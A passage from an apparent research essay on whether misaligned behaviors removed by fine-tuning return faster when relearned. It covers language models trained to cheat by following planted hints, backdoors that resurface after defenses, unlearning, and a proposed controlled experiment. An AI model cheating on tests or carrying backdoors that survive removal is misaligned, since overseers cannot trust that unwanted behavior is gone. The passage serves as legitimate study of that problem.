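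The measured traces fit this explanation but may have other causes. In one repetition with Gemma's safety data, the average log-probability per token of the first-stage texts was −1.376 for the original model, −1.152 after a first stage of 128 steps, and −1.041 after one of 1,024, although all the models had the same safety rate. The original model had not gone through the second stage either, and that stage may have made such texts more probable by itself because it used questions from the same dataset. A longer first stage may also take longer to reverse, which would make the model more familiar with the material.

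Even so, all the copies of a given model shared the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain why some relearned faster than others. The difference came from fine-tuning. Faster relearning is therefore evidence of earlier exposure, but it doesn't show when that exposure happened.

The way researchers remove a behavior also affects how fast it returns. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. They removed the behavior in several ways, then trained each resulting model on 2,000 examples of cheating. The cheating rate rose to 35.5 percent after removal by supervised fine-tuning and 36.3 percent after removal by ordinary reinforcement learning. It rose to 21.8 percent after removal by a method that started some answers partway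 through a cheating response and rewarded the model for recovering. With Qwen3-4B, removal by supervised fine-tuning lasted better than removal by this method.

Installation had also used 2,000 examples and had raised GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate from 26.1 to 70.3 percent. If the training settings were comparable, the model relearned cheating more slowly than it first learned it, partly because removal had pushed the rate well below its original level. The absence of faster relearning is therefore weak evidence that a model never had a behavior.

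### Behaviors the models could already express

Huang and colleagues' base models could already produce every behavior in the experiments, since pretraining text contains favorable reviews, harmful instructions and bad advice. Someone who favors the latent reading could therefore argue that the first stage of training only made an older tendency easier to reach, and that an entirely new behavior would leave no such trace. Answering this objection requires an experiment with a behavior that the models could not have learned in pretraining.

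Zhou's invented facts meet that requirement for knowledge. Zhou rejected 12.6 percent of the candidate facts because Qwen2.5-1.5B already ranked the intended answer first. In another condition, Zhou taught the model a wrong answer to the same question. If practice with the question had produced the savings, this training should also have sped up later learning of the right answer, but Zhou found no such benefit. The model still somewhat favored the learned answers when relearning began, but the savings remained after Zhou adjusted for this head start statistically. These results show that a new fact can leave a trace, but a fact is much narrower than a disposition.

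Backdoors are closer to an arbitrary behavior, because the link between trigger and response exists only if someone trains it in. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) describes networks from which existing defenses had apparently removed backdoors. Researchers retrained them for five passes through data that included less than 1 percent of the original number of backdoored examples. The backdoors returned quickly, while networks that had never had a backdoor did not learn one nearly as quickly.

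*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also treats quick reactivation as a sign that defenses leave backdoor features in place, but those features came from installing the backdoor rather than from a disposition the model had before.

### A forgotten first language

Savings can occur in speech recognition networks that could not have had an older disposition, because they started from random weights. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained such networks, with 109 million parameters. In the main example, they trained a network on German for 8,400 updates and then only on French. The design imitates international adoption. Adults adopted as children can relearn the sounds of a first language they no longer remember faster than people who never heard it can learn them.

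Within 4,000 updates of the switch, the network's accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German transcript fell to 25.9 percent. It would have scored 25.4 percent with shuffled audio, so it was relying almost entirely on the preceding text. Its accuracy on French eventually reached 93.6 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for networks trained only on French.

Plantinga and colleagues then trained the networks on German again. Those trained on German early reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than the French-only networks (95 percent interval 12.3 to 16.2 percent), and in 12.8 percent fewer steps than networks that had learned English before French. Most of the savings therefore came from the early German rather than from having learned another language first.

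To find which layers made German relearning faster, Plantinga and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the German-then-French and French-only networks. They briefly retrained the combined networks on French so that the parts would work together, then measured German relearning again. The advantage shrank most when they swapped the first four of the 12 layers that process the audio. These layers represent basic features of sound, while the middle layers distinguish phonemes, the sound units of a language.

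They also kept the learning rate constant after warmup, because a falling rate might have preserved the early traces. They compared how different networks organized the same recordings and found that the trace of the first language was strongest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates of first-language training, then weakened slightly in three of the four language pairs. Rehearsal priming may have a similar limit, although this test did not measure relearning speed.

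The location of the savings matters because general features can speed up relearning even if the old skill is gone. A language model might likewise quickly relearn to give bad advice because it has kept features useful for that kind of text, without having kept a tendency to give bad advice. The experiment tested a skill, transcribing German, so it can't show how dispositions behave.

Training a new model to copy only another model's outputs can avoid passing on much of such a trace. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that language models quickly relearned Korean or arithmetic after unlearning it. Researchers then trained randomly initialized models to copy the unlearned models' outputs. The copies behaved the same way but learned the missing abilities substantially more slowly.

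### Why the comparison needs a never-exposed model

Studies of fine-tuning often measure savings by comparing how fast a model learns a behavior the second time with how fast it learned it the first time. Other training between the two rounds may have changed the model's plasticity, its sharpness or its familiarity with the format. Most of these changes also affect a control model that gets the same training without earlier exposure to the behavior.

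A control can remove an apparent effect entirely. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to resist hints such as "I believe the answer is B". They then fine-tuned the models for 125 steps on harmless instructions. The Gemma models lost 19 to 45 percent of their improvement, depending on the method used to train resistance. But the original Gemma model also followed hints more often after the same fine-tuning. With that increase subtracted, the relapse was no larger than the variation between seeds.

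Relearning tests with controls can also give opposite results on different data. *UNO* (2025) compares image generators that had unlearned a category with generators that had never seen it, after 50 retraining updates. The unlearned generators produced less of the category than the never-exposed ones on handwritten digits, but more on faces. Without the control, any recovery on the digits could have been mistaken for leftover knowledge.

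The relearning data can create a misleading difference too. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that recovery of unlearned material depended more on whether the retraining text had the same sentence structure as that material than on whether it had the same topic. Both models should therefore learn from the same examples, worded differently from the installation data.

A never-exposed control has not been fine-tuned to show the behavior, though its pretraining data may have included examples of it. If a disposition that predates installation fully explained the behavior's fast return, the control would have it too and should learn the behavior just as quickly. The gap in learning speed between the exposed model and the control therefore measures what installation added.

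### A test with one latent and one arbitrary behavior

A disposition from before fine-tuning might still help the trace left by fine-tuning survive. Researchers could test this by running the comparison on a latent behavior and an arbitrary one. The latent behavior might be overconfident medical advice, which the model could already give but rarely did. The arbitrary one might be adding an invented word to every answer that mentions a color, which pretraining could not have taught.

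Researchers would first adjust the two datasets until the original model learned both behaviors at the same speed, with similar curves for behavior rate and loss. Without this step, one behavior might return sooner just because it is easier to learn.

Each behavior needs an exposed model and a control. The exposed model trains on the behavior, while the control trains for the same number of steps on ordinary answers to the same questions, matched for length and style. All four models then get the same reversal training on ordinary answers. Finally, each model trains on its assigned behavior with a fresh optimizer.

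Before this last stage, the exposed models' behavior rates should match those of their controls. Researchers should first measure how much models with the same history differ between seeds, and use that to set the tolerance. Zhou had planned to accept a distance of up to 0.03 between two models' answer probabilities, but models that differed only in their seed were 0.04 apart.

Suppose that the original model took 100 steps to learn each behavior. The table shows three possible results, with invented numbers.

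| Latent behavior: steps for exposed / control | Arbitrary behavior: steps for exposed / control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 100 | 40 / 100 | Installation left a trace in both cases, and the older disposition added nothing measurable |
| 20 / 100 | 60 / 100 | The older disposition helped the behavior return or helped its trace survive reversal |
| 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 | The earlier stages made the model faster at learning both behaviors, with or without exposure |

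The usual comparison with the original 100 steps would suggest savings of 60 percent for both exposed models, but the last row shows that the controls learned just as fast.

The result in the middle row would favor the latent reading, but it would not be conclusive on its own because, for example, the reversal data might have covered the medical questions less thoroughly than the color questions. Researchers should repeat the test with another removal method, since He and colleagues found that the method affects how quickly a behavior returns. They also need to test several pairs of behaviors, because even arbitrary behaviors can differ widely in persistence, as the 15 backdoors did.
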